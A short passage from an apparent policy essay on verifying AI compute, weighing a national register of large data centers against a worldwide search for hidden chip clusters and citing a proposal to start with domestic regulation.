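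These objections are much stronger against a worldwide search for clusters of 17 chips than against a register of large data centers, many of which are already public knowledge. A government could also start without a treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest beginning with domestic regulation and expanding it into international coordination later. A national register of large sites would cost little and give future inspectors a list to check, but other governments would have no reason to trust it until they could search for unlisted sites.
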